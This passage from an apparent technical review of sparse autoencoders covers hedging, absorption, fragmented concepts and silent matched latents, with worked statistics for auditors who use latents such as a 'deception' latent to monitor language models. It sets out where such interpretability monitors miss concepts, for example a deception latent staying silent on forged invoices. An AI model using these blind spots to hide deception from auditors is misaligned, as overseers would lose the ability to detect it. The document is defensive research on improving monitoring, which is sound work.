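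Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect hedging in *Feature Hedging*. It is easy to miss because the tilted latent still detects $f_1$ perfectly on the training data. Its activation is 0.85 when $f_1$ is alone, 1.38 when both features are present, and 0 otherwise. The fault appears only when $f_2$ is alone, where the activation is 0.53. If $f_2$ is twice as strong, the activation rises to 1.05, higher than for $f_1$ alone. Steering with the atom would also add some of $f_2$.

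A few training inputs with $f_2$ alone don't fix this, even though they show that the features are separate. If such inputs have probability $p_2$, the denominator becomes $p_1-p_2$. With $p_2=0.01$ and the other two probabilities at 0.4, the tilt grows slightly, to 32.0°, because the single atom must now also reconstruct some $f_2$-only inputs.

### Experiments with narrow dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and varied how often the features occurred together.

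| Relation | $f_2$ present when $f_1$ is | $f_2$ present when $f_1$ is not | Atom learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $f_1$ |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, or just $f_1$ under a strong L1 penalty |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

In the hierarchical case $f_1$ was present 25% of the time, so $p_1$ was 0.20 and $p_{12}$ was 0.05. The formula then predicts that the atom's $f_2$ component is 0.24 times its $f_1$ component, and the experiment gave about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help here, since a latent that includes some $f_2$ fires no more often than a clean one. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly under positive and negative correlation. (In the hierarchical case a second latent leads to absorption instead.)

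For independent features, the formula without biases would again give a tilt of 31.7°. But the SAE in the experiment had a decoder bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, and training set this bias to $0.2f_2$, the average amount of $f_2$ in the data. With the average accounted for, tilting could help only if the features were correlated.

This probably explains a disagreement about what causes hedging. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that the cause is joint occurrence, not correlation, but they set all biases to zero and restrict atoms to all-or-nothing sums of concepts. In their example with three concepts and two latents, replacing an atom for concept $j$ with one for $i+j$ lowers the loss if $j$ occurs with $i$ more often than without it. If $i$ is very common, it can meet that condition even when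 it is independent of $j$. Most SAEs have a decoder bias, so correlation looks like the better predictor of hedging for them.

In language models, Chanin and colleagues had to look for a side effect of hedging instead. If an atom includes part of a feature that has no latent, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the atom. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and compared the old atoms with those of a copy trained equally long without the additions. They measured how much more of the difference lay along the new atoms than along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, this measure was highest for dictionaries with about 4,000 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

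Researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in HTML. The old atom whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most belonged to a latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly for such links. One would expect hedging in a pair like this. However, the measure depends on how many latents the researcher adds, and an auditor can't use it to determine how much of a particular atom is wrong.

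*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a much larger synthetic test, gives an idea of how far detection by SAEs falls short. It generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. It scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of firings that are correct. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88, while probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974. Stronger correlations raised the variance the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their F1. SAEs that choose latents by matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1, so using that method to check a reading calls for caution.

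### When too few latents may fire

Hedging can also occur in a dictionary with a latent for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a model with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. One feature, $f_0$, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. They used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so L0 can be a fraction. With L0 at 2, the SAE learned all five features. With L0 at 1.8, the atoms started at the correct directions, but training moved them away. The atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of $f_0$ and no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained a negative component of $f_0$, and when it was zero, they gained no component of any other feature.

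The mechanism is similar to the single-latent case. When $f_0$ is present but its latent loses the competition for a place, the reconstruction lacks $f_0$, and another active latent can supply some of it if its atom leans that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that for TopK with tied weights and no biases, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss if some inputs have more features than the SAE has places. The slope as atom $i$ tilts towards feature $j$ is

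$$-2\,P\,\mathbb{E}[m_im_j]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present without its latent, and the expectation is the average product of the two strengths on those inputs. The paper also says that the sign flips for negatively correlated features, but the sign can't flip because both strengths are positive. The negative mixing in the experiments must come from something the proof leaves out, most likely the biases.

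In a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. A researcher using the standard comparison of reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training didn't fully repair the damage, but lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the right features.

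To choose L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose training SAEs at several values and computing the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. If many atoms contain part of the same feature, they point in more similar directions and the average rises. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also did best at an L0 of roughly 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up had an L0 below 100.

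The method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too readily and others not readily enough. Like the overlap measure of Nelson and colleagues, the average also gives little information about any single latent. Raising L0 may somewhat reduce sensitivity in rarer latents, as it did in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Huang and colleagues.

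Standard quality scores may not reveal mixing either. Mencattini and colleagues prove that the minimum possible mixing never rises as the limits on L0 and error loosen. They checked whether nine common scores follow that pattern across SAEs for Gemma, and none clearly did. For TopK SAEs, the automated score for latent descriptions contradicted the pattern in 89% of the comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This is a reason to distrust the score but not proof that it fails, because the theorem is about the best possible dictionary within each limit. A badly trained SAE can have a high L0, a large error and heavy mixing all at once.

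### One visual concept in pieces

Concepts also co-occur across neighbouring positions in an input. Vision models such as Meta's DINOv2 divide an image into small square patches and compute an activation vector for each. If one patch shows grass, the next one probably does too. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling the patches does not change the SAE's loss. The loss treats the concepts in different patches as statistically independent.

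The loss therefore does not favor one atom that covers a whole region over several atoms that each cover scattered pieces of it. In activation maps, a latent often fails to fire on parts of the object it supposedly detects, and other latents fire there instead. This fragmentation of one concept across several atoms differs from hedging, in which one atom combines two concepts.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts. It estimates one part from the neighbouring patches and uses the other for whatever remains, such as edges and small objects. A penalty makes the first part vary smoothly across the image and the second vary sharply. They compared it with ordinary SAEs on synthetic images in 300 matched runs for each of four SAE types. In every TopK run, Spatial-SAE detected the true concepts better but reconstructed the data worse. For JumpReLU, it did better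 on both.

On DINOv2, they took the best latent for each class of object or surface in a set of labelled photographs and expressed its F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's. For TopK, the average rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, still far below the probes. Some of the gain may come from the extra context, since an ordinary encoder doesn't receive the neighbouring patches. But the penalty also contributes, since adding it to the same two-part design raised F1 on the synthetic images by up to 6.9 percentage points.

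All of these experiments used images. If text dictionaries fragment concepts in the same way, a latent's inactivity on one token is weak evidence about the surrounding passage, so an auditor should also record whether the latent fires anywhere in that passage.

### Testing each concept without the other

To find out whether a latent mixes two concepts, an auditor needs inputs that separate them. Suppose a latent has the label "deception" (A), and most of the deceptive texts in the SAE's training data are also about money (B). The auditor should collect deceptive texts that have nothing to do with money and honest texts about money, as well as texts with both and with neither. For an atom tilted by 31.7°, with the same simple encoder as before and concepts of strength 1, the readings would be:

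| Input | Atom matches A | Atom tilted towards B | Atom tilted away from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B without A | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows a positive tilt. A negative tilt appears only when both concepts are present, where it lowers the reading and can cause a miss. The auditor should record the latent's values, not just whether it fired, because with a threshold of 0.6 the positive tilt would go unnoticed until a text contained an unusually strong B.

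Ordinary validation can easily miss that a latent tracks a correlated concept. If only 10 of 1,000 honest texts are about money, a latent that fires on all 10 and on none of the others has a specificity of 99% overall but zero on honest texts about money. Testing on a separate set of honest texts about money makes the problem obvious, but the set has to be reasonably large, because zero false alarms in 100 texts is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%.

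The auditor should also report how often A and B occur together, both in the validation texts and in the texts under audit, because sensitivity depends on it:

$$s = P(B\mid A)\,s_{AB} + \big(1-P(B\mid A)\big)\,s_A$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the latent's sensitivity when both concepts are present, and $s_A$ is its sensitivity when A occurs alone. Suppose these are 95% and 40%. If 90% of the deceptive validation texts are about money, the measured sensitivity is about 90%. If only 20% of the deceptive texts in the audit are about money, sensitivity drops to 51%, even though the latent hasn't changed. The co-occurrence rate in the SAE's training data also helps an auditor choose which concepts to test for mixing, but the auditor will usually have to estimate it from a small labelled sample.

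SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests that Chanin and colleagues used, includes a related check called spurious concept removal. It trains a probe on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together, so the probe confuses them. It then measures how well ablating a few latents removes the confusion. The result describes how well a dictionary separates the properties, so an auditor who relies on a particular latent still has to test that latent.

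Some concepts are hard to separate in natural text. Every text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and it may be difficult to write a text that is obviously a test of a model but contains nothing artificial. An auditor can construct strange examples to separate the concepts, but the model may also represent their strangeness, which makes it unclear what the latent responded to. Writing the examples in several unrelated ways helps a little. A latent meant to detect concept A may also respond to concept B. If B never occurs without A, this causes no false alarms in use, though it still distorts the latent's readings and the effects of steering. If B could occur without A but the auditor has no convincing examples, the evidence supports only a label for the combination, such as "deception about money".

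## Features that stay silent when their concept is present

Counting a latent's misses requires inputs known to contain the concept. People can disagree about whether a text is deceptive, so Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested SAEs on a property that is easy to verify, the first letter of a word. They found that latents systematically miss some words, and that these misses lower the training loss.

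### A latent for S that skips "short"

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to give. Gemma-2-2B does this task well. The researchers recorded the activation vector at the new word, trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, and tested on the rest. They used the probes as the reference because if a probe can identify an S from the activation vector, the vector contains information that a latent could detect.

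The latent chosen for each letter was the one whose encoder row was most similar to the direction of that letter's probe. There was usually an obvious candidate, but no dictionary matched the probes' F1. At low L0, the chosen latents tended to miss words that began with their letter, and at high L0 they tended to fire on words that began with other letters.

Latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary looked like a decent detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In one sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired there instead.

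The reconstruction still contained the S component. Latent 1085's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S component. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the model's score for S, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect near 0.5. After the researchers removed the S component from latent 1085's atom, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S component to answer, but an auditor watching only latent 6510 would have missed it.

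Chanin and colleagues counted such cases automatically, after excluding harmless misses that occur when a dictionary splits a letter into several latents. For example, it may have one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l, which together cover every case. To find these split latents, they added latents to a small probe one at a time and kept each one that raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then took the words on which all the kept latents were silent but the full probe was right, and estimated the effect of ablating each active latent. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

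Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including some newly trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method ignores words where several latents share the absorption or where the main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

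*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to all layers. This version measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds, and it also counts partial and shared absorption. But it no longer tests whether the model uses what the absorbing latent adds.

### Why the loss rewards the gap

The previous section's smallest example had a feature $f_2$ that never occurs without $f_1$, and only one latent for both. Absorption appears when each feature has its own latent. Let $f_1$ be "starts with S" and $f_2$ be "short", perpendicular and of length 1. Chanin and colleagues describe the possible solutions with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

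| | Encoder row | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $f_1-\delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2 | $f_2$ | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

On an S word other than "short", the input is $f_1$, so latent 1 has the value 1 and latent 2 is silent. On "short", the input is $f_1+f_2$. Latent 1 then has the value $1-\delta$, latent 2 has the value 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one solution over another. The L1 penalty does. If both features occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of the latent values is

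$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

The sum is smallest at $\delta=1$, where latent 1 is completely silent on "short". In the paper's toy experiment, the parent feature was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so full absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. This slightly overstates the reduction, because latent 2's atom has grown to length 1.41, while SAE training usually holds atoms at length 1. With an atom of length 1, latent 2 would need a value of 1.41 and the sum would be 0.27, still less than 0.30.

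The trained toy SAE did learn this solution. Latent 1 was silent on a fifth of the inputs that contained the parent feature. Its atom matched the parent feature perfectly, so comparing directions would not have revealed the problem.

TopK training also favors absorption, even though it has no L1 penalty. An absorbed solution uses one of the $k$ active latents on "short" instead of the two a clean solution uses, which leaves one free to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

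A latent may respond weakly to its concept instead of staying silent. When the parent's strength varied, its latent had a value of 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, and zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still had a value of 0.67 on inputs with both. An auditor who raises the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms would miss many of these weak responses.

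In an audit, deception might be the parent and forged invoices the child. If the dictionary has a latent for each, the deception latent could stay inactive on every forged invoice, and the forged-invoice latent's label need not mention deception.

Absorption figures from different papers aren't always comparable, because some authors use the word for nearly the opposite problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a single atom for a family such as fruit replaces separate atoms for apple, banana and pear. Suppose an input contains $k$ members of the family, each consisting of the shared direction plus a private part of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. The shared latent costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

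$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

Here the specific latents are missing and the general one is intact. When only one member is present, using the shared latent never gives a lower penalty, so the formula does not explain a case like "short".

### Training methods that reduce absorption

A larger dictionary makes the problem worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" because that name had its own latent.

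A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together. In the version for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents are trained to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Suppose the latent for words starting with S is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is not. If the S latent stays silent on "short", the smallest dictionary can't represent the S, and its reconstruction error rises. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Nesting doesn't protect against absorption in this way when the general and specific latents are both in the smallest dictionary.

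*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the dictionary whole and adds a penalty. For each latent, the penalty is the squared cosine similarity between its atom and the most similar other atom, multiplied by the summed activity of the two latents. A latent's activity is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a whole batch of inputs. If a parent is present on 100 inputs and its child on 20 of them, all at strength 1 and with atoms of length 1, the L1 penalty favours absorption, because the latent values sum to 120 in the clean solution and about 108 in the absorbed one. The new penalty on this pair is zero in the clean solution, where the atoms are perpendicular, and about 7.6 in the absorbed one.

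This lowered absorption on Gemma-2-2B without hurting reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but reconstructed worse. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately similar. Dictionaries contain similar atoms with different functions, such as the Pythia latents for "they" and "he/she". The subspace groups of Dalili and Mahdavi, described earlier, also reduced absorption in GPT-2.

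All these rates come from first-letter tests. They are good evidence that a training method reduces absorption in general, but an auditor can't infer the miss rate for deception from a rate of 0.05 for letters.

### New texts from a latent's own examples

Unlike letters of the alphabet, most concepts have no definitive test for whether they are present in a text. A latent can instead be tested on new texts written from its label, but if it doesn't fire, the label may be wrong. To avoid this problem, Tian and colleagues don't give the label to the language model that writes the texts. They give it only passages on which the latent fired, with the activating tokens marked. In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because labels were often too general.

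To collect the passages, Tian and colleagues ran 2 million tokens of text through Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they took ten of its strongest examples and sampled five others, favoring strong activations. They trimmed each example to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote the ten new texts in a single reply.

They sampled 10,000 latents from the million-latent dictionary and kept 2,061. These include the 1,347 mentioned earlier whose labels scored at least 0.9. Among those 1,347, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 at or below 0.2. Across all 2,061, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was 0.24, so a high label score is a poor substitute for a sensitivity test.

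The main threat to this result is that the new texts might not contain whatever the latent detects. In the blind ratings described earlier, human raters judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real examples indistinguishable. These ratings suggest that the failed texts do contain it, but they cover only 62 failed texts and 24 real ones, so the true gap could be as large as about 20 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that the raters called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated, while they rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related.

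Some failures may still come from the set-up. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before the point where the latent should have fired, and latents failed more often on these texts. Eight latents with good labels fired on none of the new texts, and Tian and colleagues think short openings may explain three of these cases.

Latents were less sensitive in wider dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline also appeared in all seven SAE designs in the SAEBench collection, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Fixing absorption therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep latents sensitive as a dictionary grows.

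The test is bad at finding absorption. If latent 6510 never fires on "short", then "short" is not among its examples, and the language model is unlikely to use it in the new texts. Even if the new texts used S words at their natural rates, a latent that misses 5% of S words and fires on all the others would have a 60% chance of scoring a perfect 1, because all ten texts would contain none of the missed words. A high score means that the latent generalises to texts like those it already fires on, which may cover only part of the auditor's concept.

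### The latents left out

Tian and colleagues dropped latents that were too rare to supply 15 examples, and latents that stopped firing on more than 10% of their examples when the examples were shortened. The second rule makes sense, because without it a latent's failure to fire on a short new text might only mean that it needed more context. But the filtering removed 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones.

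These exclusions matter for audits because whether a statement is deceptive often depends on something much earlier in the conversation, and whether a situation looks like a test may too. A latent that tracks such things could easily go silent when only ten earlier tokens remain. The finding that about 6% of well-labelled latents miss at least half of the new texts therefore applies to common latents that need little context. The figure for other latents could be higher or lower.

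The filtering also complicates the comparison of widths, since 49% of latents passed in the narrower dictionaries and only 21% in the widest. Tian and colleagues repeated the analysis with different cutoffs for the shortened examples, and again after adjusting for how often latents fire. Wider dictionaries were less sensitive each time. This makes the trend fairly believable for the kinds of latents they could test, but changing the cutoff can't provide results for latents whose context is missing.

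### Ten texts are a small sample

A latent that fires on all ten texts may still have a sensitivity well below 1. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.74 would fire on all ten about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$. At the same 5% threshold, an auditor needs 59 hits in a row to claim a sensitivity of at least 95%, and 299 to claim at least 99%.

Small samples can also give sensitive latents low scores. If all 1,347 well-labelled latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance. Tian and colleagues found 82 such latents, so some of them are probably more sensitive than their scores indicate. The 23 that scored 0.2 or less are much more likely to be real failures, because under the same assumption only about 0.1 latents would score that low by chance. Averages over hundreds of latents are more reliable than individual scores, so the small samples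 cast little doubt on the width trend.

These calculations treat the texts as independent, but the ten texts for each latent came from one reply and shared short phrases somewhat more often than real examples did, so the actual uncertainty is a bit larger. An auditor testing one important latent should get texts from several writers or models, include long ones, and choose texts because they express the concept rather than because they resemble the latent's examples.

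### What silence can show

How much a silent latent should reassure an auditor depends on its sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$. In terms of odds (the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent),

$$\text{odds after silence}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-s}{c}$$

With a specificity of 99.5%, the probability that the concept is present changes as follows:

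| Sensitivity | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 5.3% |
| 0.74 | 21% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The second row gives a cautious interpretation of a latent that fired on all ten texts. If the auditor already had good reason to suspect a text, there is a one-in-five chance that the concept is present even if the latent stays silent, so the auditor can't confidently rule it out.

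Absorption makes the calculation less favourable, because the relevant sensitivity is for the kind of text under audit. Suppose a deception latent detects 95% of deceptive texts, and the 5% it misses are forged invoices, none of which it detects. If an auditor is reviewing an accounting assistant, the latent's silence on an invoice leaves the odds that it is forged essentially unchanged.

A latent's silence is informative when the auditor has seen it fire on comparable texts. To check this, the auditor can add texts known to contain the concept to the material under audit, matched for length, format and subject, and report how many of them the latent fires on. If it fires on 59 out of 59, its silence on the remaining texts is fairly good evidence that they don't contain the concept in the form tested, but weaker evidence that they don't contain it in other forms.

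An auditor also can't conclude from a feature's silence that the model isn't representing the concept. Latent 6510 didn't activate on "short" even though the model was using the letter S to answer. Ablating the latent there would have changed nothing, and an auditor could easily have misread that as proof that the model didn't need the letter.

### Adding more latents or a probe

An auditor can reduce misses by watching several latents for one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies a text's language this way. It counts how often the latents associated with each language fire, over all tokens and layers, and picks the language with the highest count, so a miss by one latent on one token has little effect on the result.

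For a rare concept, counting any firing in the group as an alarm can add far more false alarms than correct ones. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 texts contained the concept, and one latent caught 80 of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Suppose ten latents together catch 95, but each has that same false-alarm rate and they rarely fire on the same texts without the concept. The group then raises about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, down from 14% with one latent. A small probe trained on the group's latent values can do better, because training fits a weight to each latent.

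Grouping works better for splitting than for absorption. In one dictionary that Chanin and colleagues examined, adding a second latent for the letter L raised F1 by about 0.08, because one latent covered capitals and the other lowercase. Each further latent added less than 0.01. Adding an absorbing latent, like the one for "short", fills the gap for only one word, so filling every gap could take a great many latents. Latents in a group can also stop firing in context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding a compatible adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that fired on the noun alone, so an auditor should assemble and test the group on realistic passages.

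A probe trained on the activation vectors avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on which latents are active in the code. It can still detect the S in "short" when latent 6510 is silent. The auditor can also use the probe to choose which silent texts to check for misses. In the same example, reading 50 silent texts at random finds at least one of the single latent's 20 misses about 1% of the time. If a probe ranked the silent texts and placed 15 of the 20 misses in its top 1%, reading 50 texts at random from that top 1% would find at least one miss about 53% of the time.

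Probes can learn a correlated concept from their training examples, and they can pick up information that the model never uses. When a probe and a latent disagree, an auditor therefore needs to read the text before concluding that the latent missed the concept. Probes also need labelled examples, which an auditor won't have for a concept that nobody has thought to look for.

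## Matched directions that never activate

In a small synthetic model where every feature's direction is known, Bal found near-perfect matches that never activate. These arise without any hierarchy, whereas absorption depends on one, like the one between "short" and words that start with S.

### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

The toy model compresses 32 feature strengths $x$ into eight numbers $h$ and then tries to recover them:

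$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss weights errors on the first feature most heavily, and the weight falls by 10% with each later feature. Eight dimensions are too few to represent all 32 features well, so training dropped the ten with the lowest weights and represented the other 22 well. The columns of $W$ give their true directions.

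Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on $h$ and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. With $k=4$, the SAEs recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs. With $k=13$, they recovered 11% of them on average. Bal then paired each feature with its nearest atom in one good dictionary ($k=4$) and one poor one ($k=13$), and measured three things.

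The fired fraction is the share of inputs on which the latent fires, among those containing only that feature. For ablation specificity, Bal sets the latent to zero on such inputs and divides the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio of 1 means ablation affects the feature's output no more than it affects the others on average. For steering specificity, Bal forces the latent to a fixed value on inputs without the feature and computes the same ratio, using the rise in the feature's output instead of the drop. The forced value is negative if the atom points away from the feature.

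Neither ratio is specificity in the sense of staying silent when the feature is absent. None of the three measures gives a false-alarm rate.

### How many matches were silent

The experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar have a latent that never fires. In the poor dictionary, the nearest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features (77%), but the text identifies only one of those 17 as passing the bar, with a cosine of 0.92. That fits the 11% recovery rate, which amounts to two or three features. Most of the 17 atoms were poor matches, and there is little reason to expect a latent to fire for a feature that its atom doesn't resemble.

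Bal later retrained both dictionaries with settings that make the results exactly repeatable:

| | Good dictionary ($k=4$) | Poor dictionary ($k=13$) |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of the silent matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

The poor dictionary now recovered 82% of the features. Bal says the counts changed because the new settings led training to different weights. But the earlier $k=13$ runs varied by only about 6 percentage points around their 11% average, so something else probably changed too.

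In the two dictionaries, 9% and 17% of matched directions never activate. These shares are too uncertain to rank the dictionaries, since their 95% intervals run from about 1% to 29% and from 4% to 41%. Raising the cosine threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 would have excluded only one of the five matches that never activate.

A latent can also be silent because it narrowly misses being selected for the sparse code. In the poor dictionary, one feature whose atom had a cosine of 0.924 counted as a silent match or not depending on whether the same program ran on Windows or Linux, because of rounding differences. Thirteen atoms in eight dimensions are always linearly dependent, so it isn't surprising that tiny disturbances can change the sparse code.

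### Two features on one axis

All five silent matches in the Linux run came from antipodal pairs, which are pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Suppose feature 1 points along $a$, a direction of length 1, and feature 8 points along $-a$. If only feature 1 is present at strength 1, then $h=a$. The model's output for feature 1 is positive. Its output for feature 8 would be negative, but ReLU sets it to zero. The reverse happens when only feature 8 is present. The features interfere only when both are present, which happens on one input in 400, so the model can fit two features into one dimension with little error.

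Now suppose an SAE latent has both its encoder row and its atom along $a$:

| | Only feature 1 present | Only feature 8 present |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | $a$ | $-a$ |
| Encoder score | 1 | −1 |
| Latent value after ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating the latent | Removes feature 1 from the reconstruction | None |

In the good dictionary, atom 78 was the nearest match for features 1 and 8. Recovery ignores the sign of the cosine, so this atom counts as a near-perfect match for both. Its latent fired on every input with feature 1 alone, with an ablation specificity of 535, and on no input with feature 8 alone.

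Steering still works because it skips the encoder and can set the latent to −1, a value the encoder could never output. This adds $-a$, the vector that represents feature 8, to the reconstruction. The steering specificity was 310 for feature 8 and ranged from 143 to 261 for the other four silent matches.

### The likely second atom

Bal concludes that the SAE learned one atom for each shared axis, which would make the negative feature impossible to monitor. That explanation seems incomplete, because the SAE also has to reconstruct feature 8. This feature is present on 5% of inputs, with an average squared strength of one third on those inputs. If its direction has length about 1, ignoring it would add about 0.017 to the average squared error. The $k=4$ SAEs had a total error of only about 0.011 in Bal's first set of runs, so one or more other latents must fire for feature 8.

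The simplest candidate is a second atom near $-a$. If its absolute cosine with feature 8 were even slightly below 0.9997, Bal's matching rule would choose atom 78 instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an ideal SAE with a small L1 penalty needs at most two atoms for data along a single line, and only one if more than half the data sits at one end. In Bal's model, about 90% of inputs contain neither feature and sit at zero, between the two ends, so Dorrell's result predicts two opposite atoms. The proof doesn't cover TopK, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found such pairs in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a nearly opposite encoder row and atom.

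An auditor can avoid this problem by matching on the signed cosine and then checking that the chosen latent fires on examples of the concept. If the signed match is poor, the auditor should look for latents that fire on those examples.

Labeling the two ends of an axis as opposites without testing them would also be a mistake. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose latents can take negative values. In a blinded audit, a judge could rarely identify opposite meanings in the two sides of a latent, or in nearly opposite pairs in ordinary SAEs, so the negative side of an "honesty" latent, for example, may have nothing to do with deception.

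The meaning can also change between texts. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with one opposite pair and used a judge model to determine which latent's examples each continuation resembled. The judgments were uncertain 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. A label supported by a steering test on one text may therefore fail on another.

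### A small check on GPT-2

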